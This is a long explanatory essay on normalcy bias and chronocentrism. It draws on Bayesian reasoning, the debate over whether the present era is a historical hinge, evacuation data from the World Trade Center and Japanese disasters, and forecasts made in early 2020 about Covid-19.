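# Normalcy bias and the tendency to underrate how unusual one's own time is

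## Two opposite errors about one's own time

Normalcy bias is the tendency to disbelieve or play down signs that a disaster, or some other break with the ordinary, is happening. Chronocentrism is the belief, beyond what the evidence supports, that one's own period is more important or exceptional than others. These errors distort judgement in opposite directions, and a person can make either one in response to the same claim. Suppose an article argues that the present decade will decide the future of humanity. If a reader accepts this and the decade turns out ordinary, the reader has repeated the mistake of many earlier people who thought that history culminated in them. A reader who dismisses the article when it is right resembles the Londoner of 1913 described by the economist John Maynard Keynes, who took a world on the edge of collapse to be "normal, certain, and permanent".

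In *An Embarrassing Confession*, the history student benarmus quotes that line from Keynes and feels pulled both ways. In 2022 the student expected a lifetime of gradual change, with American power slowly declining, people living longer and the twenty-first century mattering less than the twentieth. The student now thinks that, because of AI, the next hundred years will very probably bring greater risks and rewards than any earlier period, and is embarrassed to say so. Historians have reason to be embarrassed by such a claim, because a period's importance depends on who is ranking it, and someone who studies seventeenth-century Britain will tend to find it important. But the student also observes that people act as if their circumstances will last, even people who sincerely say they won't.

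### What the two words cover

The sociologist Jib Fowles coined "chronocentrism" in the journal *Futures* in 1974 for the belief that one's own times are the most important and that other periods matter less. *Chronocentrism*, a blog post the economist Marc Bellemare wrote just after the world's population reached seven billion, compares it to ethnocentrism, with time in place of ethnicity. His examples include Francis Fukuyama's thesis that history ends in liberal capitalism and Jeremy Rifkin's thesis that work is coming to an end.

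Some writers use "chronocentrism" more narrowly, to mean neglect of the past. Rock (2005), in *Chronocentrism and British criminology*, found from citations and interviews that criminologists tend to ignore work more than about fifteen years old. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) describes something similar among AI students, who talk about their skills, and even their degrees, as having sell-by dates. Neglect of the past strengthens the broader belief that one's own time is exceptional, because people who know little about earlier upheavals have little to compare the present one with.

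Memory may also contribute to the impression that history is speeding up. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber found that the gaps between history's great turning points kept halving. He placed writing 64 lifetimes before a point around 2040, printing 16 lifetimes before it, and so on down to a quarter of a lifetime. He then questioned the pattern himself, remarking that important events always seem to speed up towards whoever is looking back, which may be why there have always been prophets.

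Fowles's wording leaves open whether the belief is mistaken, and sometimes it isn't. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) gives an ancient example of the bias. Li Si, an adviser to the king of the Chinese state of Qin, urged him to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did conquer them, in 221 BC, and emperors ruled China, with interruptions, until 1912. Li Si exaggerated how unique the moment was, but he was right that it was a turning point. The definition needs the clause about evidence because only the part of the belief that goes beyond the evidence is an error.

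The term "normalcy bias" comes from the study of disasters, where the warning signs are things like smoke or a siren and ordinary life is disrupted within minutes or hours. Researchers have examined it most closely in evacuations, including that of the World Trade Center in 2001. benarmus extends the term to how a person pictures the coming century. This is a natural extension, but evidence about people evacuating a building does not necessarily apply to people reading about technology.

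### Expecting, preferring and noticing

"Clinging to the status quo" can mean three different things: expecting things to stay as they are, preferring that they do, or failing to notice that they have already changed. The first is a forecast and may be called a status-quo expectation.

Psychologists and economists have tested the preference for existing conditions most directly under the name "status quo bias". *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) reports the answers of 486 economics students at Boston University and Harvard to a questionnaire about hypothetical decisions. In one question, students had inherited a large sum and had to choose between a moderate-risk share, a high-risk share and two kinds of bond. Other students got the same four options, but their inheritance already included a large holding in one of them, and switching out of it cost almost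 nothing. Across the questionnaire, students were more likely to choose an option when it was the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser illustrate the size of the effect with an election, as a metaphor rather than an explanation of real elections. If two candidates would split the vote evenly when neither held office, an incumbent would win 59% to 41%. The bias grew with the number of options and shrank when people strongly preferred one of them. A later preregistered replication, *Revisiting status quo bias*, with samples of 311 and 316 Americans, found strong support for the bias in three of the four scenarios it repeated.

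Status quo bias concerns what people prefer, not what they expect. In an example from Samuelson and Zeckhauser, the West German government had to move a small town to make way for a strip mine, and its planners offered the residents scores of layouts for the new site. The residents chose one very much like the old town's, with its winding streets, though they knew the old town was about to disappear. People can also expect the status quo to continue without preferring it, like a tenant who hates the flat but fully expects to be living there in ten years.

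Writers on forecasting conflate status quo bias, which is a bias in choices, with the expectation that things will continue as they are. *What we got wrong*, a review of failed predictions by the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), cites the idea that China would eventually democratise as an example of "status quo bias". That idea involves no choice, and it predicts an enormous change. Presumably the EUISS means that forecasters expected an existing trend, the spread of democracy, to continue. That is an expectation that the process producing events will stay the same, and a person can hold it while predicting upheaval.

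Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that their questionnaire could not capture people's failure to notice a decision, because it always listed the alternatives. In daily life, people often have to recognize that there is a decision to make, and those who don't keep the status quo by default. Failing to notice is an error about the present, whereas a status-quo expectation concerns the future. In the magazine Persuasion, Yascha Mounk accuses his contemporaries of failing to notice, writing that the importance of AI is as obvious as that of the Industrial Revolution should have been in early nineteenth-century Manchester. Whether the Industrial Revolution's importance was obvious to people at the time is an empirical question, and the answer affects how much blame anyone deserves for missing such things.

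Telling people to weigh their options evenly might weaken a preference for the status quo, though Samuelson and Zeckhauser doubted it would do much. It does not help someone who has not noticed that anything is happening.

### Four outcomes

Contemporaries can misjudge a development in two ways. They can call it a turning point when it later proves not to be one, or fail to call it one when it later proves to be.

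| | It was a turning point | It was not |
|---|---|---|
| **Contemporaries said it was** | Correct call: the Qin conquest, as Li Si saw it | False positive: the end of marriage |
| **Contemporaries did not** | False negative: women's mass entry into paid work | Correct silence: most developments, nearly all forgotten |

Both errors in the table come from the EUISS review. Rising divorce rates from the 1960s on led several futurists to predict that marriage would die out. Marriage rates fell to about half their former level, but stabilised in the 1990s. The same profession failed to foresee the role women would play in the labour force, and the EUISS suggests that this was partly because most futurists were men. One group of forecasters therefore made both mistakes over roughly the same decades. This is compatible with a bias, since a person can be too ready to believe in one kind of change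 and still fail to see another.

Cases are harder to sort into columns than into rows, because what contemporaries said is often written down, while whether something was a turning point depends on a later judge and a standard. The marriage forecast correctly predicted a steep decline but wrongly predicted extinction, so a more lenient judge might have placed it one column to the left.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

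To say that people react too much or too little, one needs a standard for the right amount. Bayes' rule supplies it, most conveniently in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Underreaction means changing the odds less than Bayes' rule prescribes, and overreaction means changing them more.

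Suppose that 100 of 2,000 developments, or 5%, are real turning points, and that contemporaries announce 60% of the real ones and 15% of the others as turning points. They then announce 60 real turning points and 285 false ones, so the probability that an announced turning point is real is 60 out of 345, or about 17%. A reader who hears the announcement and stays at 5% has underreacted, while one who jumps to 60% has overreacted by confusing the chance that a real turning point gets announced with the chance that an announced one is real. Contemporaries say nothing about 40 real turning points and 1,615 other developments, so silence lowers the probability from 5% to about 2.4%.

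If chronocentrism raises the rate of false announcements from 15% to 60%, the likelihood ratio falls to 1, and an announcement is no longer evidence either way. If normalcy bias instead lowers the rate of true announcements from 60% to 15%, with false ones back at 15%, the ratio is again 1. Both errors make alarms less informative, but they also make the absence of alarms less informative, which people who cite chronocentrism tend to leave out. In neither case does an announcement lower the probability below where it started. A reader who thinks that people always announce turning points therefore has a reason to ignore the announcement and go back to the base rate, but not to think the claim less likely than if nobody had made it.

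### The discount

People also use chronocentrism as an argument outside the history of ideas. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, Freddie deBoer argues against expecting AI to overturn civilisation. He allows that somebody could live at a special time, but says the claim would have to overcome "our natural presentism and chauvinism". He compares a hundred-year life with 300,000 years of human existence and gets 0.33%. Scott Alexander's reply, *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, disputes the whole approach, and the SSC Podcast version corrects the figure to 0.033%, or one in 3,000.

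MacAskill gives the argument its most careful form. The target is a claim by the philosopher Derek Parfit that we live at the "hinge of history", which MacAskill sharpens into the claim that people alive now are among the very most influential who will ever live. Influence here means how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources now, instead of investing it. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million. To get from there to one in ten takes a likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, of about 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance yields about 3, and statisticians call 100 decisive. (A footnote in the chapter gives the formula for posterior odds under the name of the Bayes factor, but the sums use the term in its ordinary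 sense.)

MacAskill adds that the conclusion that we live at the hinge of history is "fishy" as well as improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, yet nobody doubts their eyes on seeing a jumbled one. A pack in perfect order is suspicious because there is a rival explanation, that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, bad reasoning could explain why we seem to live at the hinge of history, and MacAskill names two sources of it. Present events are more vivid than past or future ones, and people who want more done about extinction risk have a motive to find the risk high. Both would make the present seem more pivotal than it is. MacAskill does not weigh them against any bias that would make a real hinge look ordinary.

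With a prior of one in 100 million, that omission does little harm. Unreliable reasoning, whichever way it errs, leaves a person at the prior, which is practically zero. But the prior depends heavily on what one counts. Starting from deBoer's one in 3,000, the likelihood ratio needed to reach one in ten is about 330, roughly thirty thousand times smaller than MacAskill's. The two claims differ, though, and Mogensen (2022) argues in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* that MacAskill's definition of influence is ambiguous. A reasonable prior might be higher still for a looser claim, such as that AI will change the world as much as industrialisation did.

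When the prior is modest, the direction of the bias matters a great deal. A reader might start with a one-in-twenty probability that this decade is decisive and judge the evidence to have a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises the probability to about 51%. Remembering that people exaggerate the importance of their own times, the reader then cuts the ratio to 4, which gives 17%. This is sound if people usually overstate such evidence fivefold. If they understate it as often and by as much, the original 20 was a fair estimate and the 4 is five times too low. The discount is therefore justified only if the errors run mostly one way, and anyone who applies it to AI or anything else needs some evidence that they do.

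benarmus objects to MacAskill on a different ground: by this rule nobody could ever conclude that they were living at a hinge, not even the physicists at Los Alamos in 1945. Strictly that isn't so, since enough evidence can beat any prior, as a glance at the jumbled pack does. But evidence about the future is rarely like a glance at a table, and in practice the rule would have most people at a real hinge miss it. Someone might accept that price, on the grounds that there are so few hinges and so many false alarms. It is still a price, and it falls entirely in the false-negative cell.

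### Which cases can count as evidence

A historical case is useful evidence here only if contemporaries recorded their expectations before the outcome, and the outcome is now known. Evacuations, the first weeks of Covid-19, industrialisation in Britain, and expert forecasts about flight, nuclear energy and solar power all qualify, but most of them are famous, largely because somebody important was badly wrong. In the example of 2,000 developments, an anthology of embarrassing quotations would draw on the 40 turning points that contemporaries missed. It would leave out the 1,615 developments that they rightly ignored, because people rarely remember dull predictions that came true. Anthologies of failed prophecies of doom have the same defect. Such cases can show that an error happens, and sometimes how it happens, but not how often. Comparing the lengths of the two kinds of anthology wouldn't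 show that either.

Estimating how often each error occurs requires a record kept by someone who did not know what would later matter. Archives occasionally provide one. For example, a collection of two million diplomatic cables preserves unimportant messages alongside important ones. In a laboratory, experimenters can set the odds in advance, calculate the answer Bayes' rule prescribes, and measure how far people's judgments fall short of it or overshoot it.

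## Delay in disasters: the World Trade Center in 2001 and other evacuations

Systematic research on how people behave in disasters began in the United States in the early 1950s. According to Tierney's *Disaster Preparedness and Response* (1993), the government sponsored it to predict how the public would react during and after a nuclear attack. In a 1986 inventory of the findings, the sociologist Thomas Drabek reported that people first respond to a disaster warning with disbelief. Haim Omer and Nahman Alon used the term "normalcy bias" in the *American Journal of Community Psychology* in 1994 for underestimating the probability of a disaster or the disruption it would cause, though they may not have been the first to use it.

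Normalcy bias in this sense is a mistaken belief, but evacuation studies mostly measure behaviour, typically the minutes between the first sign of trouble and a person's departure. Someone may fully believe a warning and still be slow to leave, so a long delay does not by itself show normalcy bias.

### How long people waited in the towers

On 11 September 2001 hijackers flew an airliner into the north tower of the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. and another into the south tower about sixteen minutes later. The south tower collapsed at 9:59 and the north tower at 10:28. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which investigated the evacuation, estimated that about 17,400 people were in the towers when the first plane struck and that roughly 2,150 of them died. Its investigators interviewed 803 survivors by telephone, 440 from the north tower and 363 from the south, and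 held longer face-to-face interviews and six focus groups.

NIST measured delay from when a person first noticed something was wrong to when they left their floor. The average was about six minutes in each tower, but a few people who stayed for more than half an hour raised it. Half the survivors had left within three to five minutes, depending on the part of the building, and in most parts the most common reported delay was a minute or less. About nine in ten survivors of each tower had set off before the second plane hit.

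The telephone survey also covered what people did before they left:

| Before leaving their floor | North tower | South tower |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to others | 70% | 75% |
| Gathered belongings | 46% | 57% |
| Helped others | 30% | 34% |
| Searched for others | 23% | 32% |
| Talked on the telephone | 16% | 16% |
| Continued working | 3% | 6% |

The last row comes closest to normalcy bias as Omer and Alon described it, and it is the smallest. In the interviews, a survivor from the sixties of the north tower described going back to the fax machine after finding that some documents had not gone through, feeling safe because of documentaries about the building. When a colleague advised someone on one of the highest floors of the south tower to leave because of a fire next door, that person packed a bag, planning to go to the gym and then come back up. But most people who delayed were talking,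 packing or looking for colleagues, which people can do even when they are fully convinced that something terrible has happened.

The sample is seriously limited because it includes only survivors. This matters less for the north tower, where the crash destroyed all three stairwells at the impact floors and nobody above the 91st floor escaped, however quickly they reacted. In the south tower, survival depended on speed. People above the 78th floor, the lowest that the second plane hit, had sixteen minutes to get below it, and NIST estimates that about three-quarters did. Nearly all the others died and could not be interviewed about why they had stayed. Survivors from those upper floors delayed 4.2 minutes on average, compared with 6.3 and 7.1 minutes for the floors below, but NIST warns that the absence of those who died may explain the difference.

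### What lengthened the delay

NIST and the researchers Erica Kuligowski and Dennis Mileti used the telephone interviews to work out why some people took longer than others. Both analyses used path analysis, which links a series of regression equations. The first equation predicts how much danger a person felt from the damage they saw, their floor and the information that reached them. The others predict whether the person looked for more information, how much they did to prepare, and how long they delayed. The method can separate direct influences on delay from those that work through an intermediate step.

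Kuligowski and Mileti (2009), in *Modeling Pre-Evacuation Delay by Occupants in World Trade Center Towers*, found longer delays among people who saw more signs of damage, obtained or sought more information, did more before leaving and regarded the event as more serious. If people had stayed because they thought nothing was wrong, those who saw smoke and fallen ceilings should have left sooner. In NIST's account of the north tower, signs of damage and a long way down led people to look for information. What they learned led them to prepare, and preparing took time. In the south tower, a sense of personal danger was an additional step in this process. That sense had no direct effect on delay in either tower.

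Among people who had seen the same signs and done the same things, those on higher floors left sooner. But people higher in the north tower were also more likely to see damage and look for an explanation, which slowed them down. The median delay was five minutes just below the impact zone and three minutes lower down.

The equations account for 49% of the variation in delay in the north tower and 56% in the south, which NIST calls extraordinarily high for a study of evacuation. Some of this fit is close to a truism, since anyone who does several things before leaving will leave later, as NIST remarks. Seeing damage may have delayed people, but people who stayed longer also had more time to see smoke spread, and NIST treats delay as a cause of seeing damage in a separate model of time spent on the stairs. The influence probably ran both ways. The interviews are therefore stronger evidence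 that people were busy before leaving than that alarming sights slowed them down.

Other people also influenced the delay. Kuligowski later analysed 245 face-to-face interviews and concluded that people in the towers developed new social norms and courses of action based on how they interpreted events. Someone on a floor in the fifties of the south tower described colleagues standing "kind of paralyzed", unsure whether they were supposed to close the trading desk and call it a day. Among survivors, 14% in the north tower and 21% in the south said they left mainly because they were told to.

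Instructions could also hold people back. At about 9:00 a public announcement in the south tower said that the fire was in the other building, that theirs was secure and that they should return to their offices. A second announcement two minutes later, one minute before a plane hit the south tower, said they could leave if conditions on their floor warranted it. Many who heard the first announcement on the stairs kept going down, but others went back up.

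### From warning to action

Sociologists who study warnings usually divide the response to a warning into steps. People must hear the warning, understand it, believe it, decide that it applies to them, confirm it and then act. They can stop at any step, and only some of these stops involve normalcy bias.

Staff in the north tower's lobby repeatedly ordered an evacuation over the loudspeakers, but few people upstairs heard them because the crash had wrecked communications equipment. In the south tower, the two contradictory announcements were hard to make sense of, and it was harder for people to feel that they were in danger themselves because the burning building was the one next door. When south tower survivors first realised that something was wrong, 52% thought that other people's lives were at risk, but only 29% thought their own were. In the north tower the figures were 48% and 41%.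 The south tower's gap of 23 points is compatible with normalcy bias, which affects whether people believe a warning and take it personally, but it is also what one would expect of people who correctly observed that the fire was in another building.

Researchers call the confirming stage "milling", when people ask colleagues, phone relatives, look out of windows and search the news before doing anything decisive. Drabek reported in 2001 that most people who are asked to leave ahead of a disaster check with four or more sources first. *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, a 2013 Gizmodo article, explains milling as a search for reassurance, in which people keep asking until somebody says everything is fine.

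The New York interviews give that explanation little support. In the north tower, 28% of survivors said they had deliberately looked for information. Of these, 81% wanted to know what had happened, 17% whether to leave and 12% whether to stay. More than four in ten failed to find what they were looking for. In NIST's analysis, people who looked for information were more likely to begin preparing to leave, which is hard to explain if they were looking for an excuse to stay.

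### The claim that 80% of people show the bias

Writers on disasters often repeat that about 80% of people display normalcy bias. One source cited for the figure is the Gizmodo article, which puts it at about 70% and adds that 10–15% of people "freak out" and another 10–15% act appropriately. The article lists four sources at the end (two academic journals, a book on natural risk and the magazine *Time*) but doesn't link the percentage to any one of them.

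The 70% figure may have begun as a count of people who talked to others before leaving the World Trade Center. *Time* reported in 2005 that at least 70% of survivors had done so, and NIST's survey found 70% in the north tower and 75% in the south. If the figure comes from there, a writer at some point mistook talking to a colleague for a failure to believe in the disaster. This origin is a guess, but no fixed share could be right, because the proportion of people who react too slowly depends on the hazard, the warning and what counts as too slow. In the Japanese evidence below, fewer than one person in a hundred evacuated during one flood season, while about two-thirds of the survivors in one survey said they had evacuated in a tsunami.

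### Knowing the route and not taking it

After a landslide killed 75 people in Hiroshima Prefecture in 2014, the prefecture ran a disaster education campaign. Ohtake (2021), in *Can nudges save lives?*, reports that the share of residents who had checked shelters and evacuation routes rose from 13.2% in 2015 to 57.2% in 2018. When heavy rain came in 2018, 0.74% of people evacuated. If the 57.2% and 0.74% figures describe the same population, at most about one in 77 prepared residents evacuated.

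Such a small number is less damning than it looks, because a person in a solid building on safe ground has no reason to spend a wet night in a school gymnasium. The more important figure is how many people on dangerous slopes stayed put, which a prefecture-wide percentage doesn't show. Still, the contrast makes it unlikely that most people stayed because they didn't know where to go.

Ohtake, an economist, offers several other explanations. Leaving is sure to involve a journey, discomfort and a loss of privacy, while the benefit depends on a landslide that may never come. Residents may have weighed these correctly and stayed. They may also have planned to leave as soon as an advisory came and then put it off when it did, which economists call present bias. And people who see evacuation as a sure loss may prefer to gamble on losing nothing, as people often do when all their options look like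 losses. None of these explanations requires residents to doubt the forecast or underestimate the chance of a landslide.

People also take cues from their neighbours. Someone who senses danger may stay if nobody else leaves, and others follow when some people go. Ohtake and colleagues tested messages based on this by asking Hiroshima residents what they would do in an imaginary rainstorm. Some residents read that most past evacuees had left because people around them were leaving, and that by leaving, the reader could save the lives of people close to them. This made them more likely to say they would evacuate. But stated intentions are a weak guide to behaviour in a prefecture where so many people had checked the route and so few took it.

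### The tsunami of 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan at 2:46 p.m., and the tsunami reached the coast of Iwanuma seventy minutes later. By chance, researchers had surveyed the city's older residents seven months before. Aida, Hikichi and colleagues (2017), in *Risk of mortality during and after the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake*, followed 860 people aged 65 or over in the coastal district, of whom 33 died on the day. Because the survey came before the disaster, the data include people who died as well as those who lived, unlike interviews with survivors.

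Distance from the sea made by far the largest difference. About 10% of those living within a kilometre of the coast died, against 0.5% of those two kilometres or more inland. Severe depressive symptoms before the disaster were associated with about four times the odds of dying, though this estimate rests on five deaths among 39 people, and the true figure could be anywhere from just above one to thirteen. People who lived with others died more often than people who lived alone. This difference could be due to chance, but Aida and colleagues suggest that some residents died because they stayed to help a relative, a reason for delay unrelated to misjudging the danger from the sea.

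They also list "normality bias" as a possible cause of late evacuation, along with power loss and communications failures. Their study recorded who died but did not measure what people believed, so the bias is only a hypothesis there.

Survivors elsewhere on the coast described themselves as more active. Sugiura, Nouchi and colleagues (2020), in *Survival-oriented personality factors are associated with various types of social support*, analysed questionnaires from 1,412 people in tsunami-affected areas, a response rate of 39%. Of these, 959 (68%) said they had evacuated to avoid the tsunami. More than half of the evacuees said they had urged someone else to go, and 42% said others had encouraged them. Talking with others counts as delay in an office tower evacuation, but here it also spread the warning.

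Most of the remaining respondents had not evacuated, and the damage to their homes was generally lighter. Sugiura and colleagues infer that these people probably lived where a tsunami seemed less likely to reach them. Some of them therefore had good reason to stay. But the survey covered only survivors, so it doesn't show how many people misjudged their danger or how badly.

### When it is reasonable to check first

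Many delays that look foolish afterwards followed from a sensible policy. Suppose that one fire alarm in a hundred signals a real fire, that leaving the building takes half an hour out of the workday, and that checking takes three minutes. Someone who leaves at every alarm loses about fifty hours to false alarms for each real fire. Someone who checks first loses about five hours but leaves the real fire three minutes late. Whether checking first is better depends on how much those three minutes matter. They usually mattered little to people below the impact zone in the north tower, which stood for 102 minutes, but they could decide whether someone high in the south tower survived. People there could not have known this at the time.

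Disaster planners have also defended checking. Tierney summarises ten planning principles from the sociologist E. L. Quarantelli, one of which is that good plans should "help delay impulsive reactions" until valid information is available. But Quarantelli was advising the organisations that respond to disasters, and a fire brigade that waits for information is usually in less danger than an office worker who does. In the same summary, Tierney stresses that people in disasters largely behave as they do at other times, and advises planners to build on this instead of asking for unfamiliar behaviour.

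Delay is harder to defend when the evidence of danger is stronger. A fire alarm is poor evidence of a fire because it so often goes off without one, but few people in the north tower were responding to an alarm. People there had felt the building lurch, and some could see flames. Skyscrapers almost never lurch for trivial reasons. By Bayes' rule, such evidence should overwhelm a low starting probability of an emergency within seconds. People then had little need to establish whether there was an emergency, though they still had reason to ask which stairwell was clear.

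The south tower is a harder case. At 9:00 a person there knew of a fire in another building, debris was falling outside, and an official announcement had called their own building secure. Almost nobody had reason to expect a second airliner. Going back to a desk on the upper floors could be fatal, but it does not follow that those who went back underreacted to the evidence they had. Had the second plane never come, those who ignored the announcement might have looked overcautious. NIST estimates that early departures from the south tower, together with the lifts that some people used, saved about 3,000 lives. That is a strong argument for a policy of leaving early, whether or not the people who stayed were biased, because a needless walk downstairs is only a small inconvenience.

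### Alerts that came to nothing

In February 2010 the authorities issued the highest level of tsunami alert for the Iwanuma area, and residents evacuated. The waves did not reach the land. A lower-level alert came two days before the March 2011 disaster, and again no water came ashore. Aida and colleagues think these experiences gave some residents a false sense of security and delayed their evacuation on 11 March.

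Near misses can make people less cautious because people learn from outcomes, and in a near miss nothing happened. It is reasonable to trust an alert system less if it often warns of waves that never arrive. But an alert without a flood can mean either that there was no danger or that a dangerous wave stopped short of the sea wall. People who treat the second case like the first mistake good luck for evidence of safety.

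Even a resident who counts both alerts as false alarms should change their mind only a little. Suppose they believe, as firmly as if they had watched ten alerts, that one alert in ten brings waves ashore. The two false alarms should lower that estimate to one in twelve. The earthquake of March 2011, which cut off the electricity, should then have raised it by far more. A resident who concluded from the two false alarms that they could ignore the next alert had overreacted to weak evidence, and on the afternoon of the tsunami this would have looked exactly like normalcy bias.

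## Covid-19 in early 2020

An epidemic gives people more time to react than a fire or a tsunami does. About ten weeks passed between the first reports of a new pneumonia in China, in late December 2019, and 11 March 2020, when the World Health Organization (WHO) called Covid-19 a pandemic. During those weeks anyone could look up the latest case count, and officials, journalists and forecasters wrote down their expectations before they knew the outcome.

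### January to mid-March

The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 January. The next day the director-general rated the risk as very high in China and high worldwide, but did not declare an emergency. By 27 January the WHO had counted 2,798 cases. It declared an emergency on 30 January and advised countries not to interfere unnecessarily with travel and trade. By 9 February Covid-19 had killed more people than the 774 who died in 2002–03 of SARS, which is caused by a related coronavirus. On 15 February the director-general said that the outbreak was still mainly a concern for China and that nobody could predict which way it would go.

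Parts of the American press were more reassuring. In Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), Scott Alexander recalls a Vox tweet denying that this would be a deadly pandemic, a Daily Beast article calling flu the real threat and a *New York Times* piece titled "The pandemic panic". He took these from a list of embarrassing coverage, so they don't show what typical coverage was like. Investors were also not worried, and the stock market reached a record high on 12 February.

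Some people knew the alarming estimates but did not act on them. In *Why we fail to prepare for disasters*, the journalist Tim Harford (2020) describes interviewing an epidemiologist in mid-February. She told him that the virus would probably escape containment, might then infect more than half the world, and killed a little under 1% of those infected. Harford believed her and worked out that this meant about 50 million deaths, but he carried on as usual, without selling shares or buying masks.

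The British government was in a similar position. The *Module 2 Report* of the UK's public inquiry, led by Baroness Hallett, found that all four governments of the United Kingdom knew of a worst-case scenario in which up to 80% of the population caught the virus. Yet Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not chair a meeting of COBRA, the government's emergency committee, until early March, according to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine. Around the same time, he cheerfully told the public that he had been shaking hands with everybody at a hospital with coronavirus patients. On 9 March, President Trump pointed out that only 22 Americans had died.

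The UK locked down on 23 March. Hallett calls February "a lost month" and cites evidence that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. That figure is less certain than the dates because it is an estimate of something that never happened.

Peltonen (2022), in *Popper's Critical Rationalism as a Response to the Problem of Induction*, attributes the WHO's caution to its experts' reasoning from SARS and MERS, coronaviruses that health authorities had contained. The experts wanted more data before departing from that pattern. *Science for Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) notes that independent reviews of the responses to both SARS and Covid-19 criticised authorities for waiting for "sufficient" evidence. The WHO had predicted in 2018 that the next pandemic would begin with "an initial delay in recognizing it". Its wait for proof was not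 the same as disbelief, since it called the global risk high on 23 January but required stronger evidence before recommending drastic action.

### The superforecasters' 3%

Few officials said how likely they thought a pandemic was, but the "superforecasters" of the company Good Judgment did. These forecasters had been among the most accurate 1–2% in tournaments that the US government funded between 2011 and 2015, or had later excelled on the company's public website. The question, Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), opened on 28 January and was about the WHO's total on 20 March. The highest of its five possible answers was "more than 200,000".

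On 20 February, the superforecasters put the probability of more than 200,000 cases by 20 March at 3%. Two weeks later they saw no reason to change their minds, according to *It's the ignorance, stupid*, a news item from Cambridge's Winton Centre. The WHO's count passed 200,000 on 19 March and reached 234,073 the next day (WHO, 2020).

Events with a 3% probability do happen, so one miss does not prove the forecast was unreasonable. In mid-February the growth in reported cases had slowed, and the total was still under 100,000. It had to more than double within a month to pass 200,000, and it did because outbreaks grew rapidly in South Korea, Iran and Europe. The superforecasters were in effect betting that other countries would contain the virus, a status-quo expectation that had been correct for SARS.

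Their forecast a week before the deadline is harder to defend. The WHO had counted 125,288 cases by 12 March, about 7,000 more than a day earlier. In Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), published on 13 March, the superforecasters gave 86% to a total between 100,000 and 200,000, and 13% to anything higher. According to the commentary, the total would reach about 190,000 at the current rate, but growth could easily speed up. If the total instead grew by the same percentage every day, about 6%, it would reach 198,000, just under the threshold. Even 6% was too low a rate to project, because it combined China's slowing outbreak with much faster ones elsewhere, and the total would grow faster as those made up more of it.

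The question writers also seem to have expected a limited outbreak. On 21 February, when the WHO had reported about 2,000 deaths, Good Judgment Open asked how many there would be by 1 June (*How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19)*, 2020). The answer "more than 5,500" was already correct by 15 March, eleven weeks before the deadline.

Specialists did no better in the short run. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed infectious disease modelers weekly from 18 February. In the first four surveys, their median forecast of US cases at the end of the week was on average 51% too low. In mid-March the experts' average guess for 29 March was 20,000 cases. The actual count was 122,653, and only three experts had allowed for a number that high even in their worst case, according to the news site UnHerd.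 Some of the surge came from wider testing, which made reported cases rise faster than infections.

But in that same week the experts gave a 45% probability to more than 250,000 American deaths by the end of the year. The reported total was 336,802. They badly underestimated the following two weeks even though they understood how bad the pandemic could become.

### Exponential growth bias

One reason for such errors is exponential growth bias, the tendency to project compounding growth as closer to a straight line than it is. Suppose a country has 1,000 cases and the number doubles every three days. It had 500 cases three days ago, so someone who expects the recent increase to continue will predict 500 more cases every three days.

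| Days from now | Doubling every three days | Adding 500 every three days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 9 | 8,000 | 2,500 |
| 15 | 32,000 | 3,500 |
| 30 | 1,024,000 | 6,000 |

After three days the straight-line forecast is 25% too low, which is easy to blame on chance. After thirty days it is too low by a factor of about 170. This error differs from normalcy bias, because a person can take an outbreak seriously, expect it to grow every day, and still be wrong by this much. The opposite mistake is to assume that doubling continues indefinitely. At this rate everyone in the world would have caught the virus within ten weeks, but real epidemics slow down before that.

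Psychologists had known for decades that people tend to underestimate exponential growth. In 1975 William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria found that people asked to forecast an exponential process often gave answers a tenth of the correct value. Later experiments found the same bias even among mathematically sophisticated people and people paid for accurate answers.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans in the second half of March 2020. In one, participants guessed the total number of US cases on each of the previous five days. On average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, making the curve flatter than the real one. Conservatives made this error more than liberals. Some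 of the error may have come from not following the news, since a person who had heard one recent total but not the daily counts might also guess too flat a curve.

Lammers and colleagues then tried to correct the error. Before guessing, half the participants in a new sample read three sentences saying that many people wrongly assume steady growth and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses rose more steeply than the other half's, and they supported social distancing more strongly, though the instruction removed only part of the bias. Because participants read both the warning and the doubling time, this study can't show which of the two helped.

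The last study gave everyone the current total and the doubling time, and asked for a forecast fifteen days ahead. Some participants gave only the final number, while others first estimated the total at three-day intervals. Five doublings multiply a number by 32, which is easier to see one doubling at a time. Those who went step by step gave final estimates 2.7 times as high, and were more supportive of social distancing and a lockdown. Since both groups had the same facts, this is the best evidence in the paper that people failed to work out what the numbers they already had implied. The researchers asked about support immediately after the exercise, so how long the effect lasted is unknown.

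### Acting on a small probability

Some people did prepare early. Alexander's examples include Bill Gates, the economist Robin Hanson and the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who wrote in February that preparing was a civic duty. Alexander doubts that they thought a pandemic was more likely than the experts did. He thinks they were better at deciding what to do about a 10% chance.

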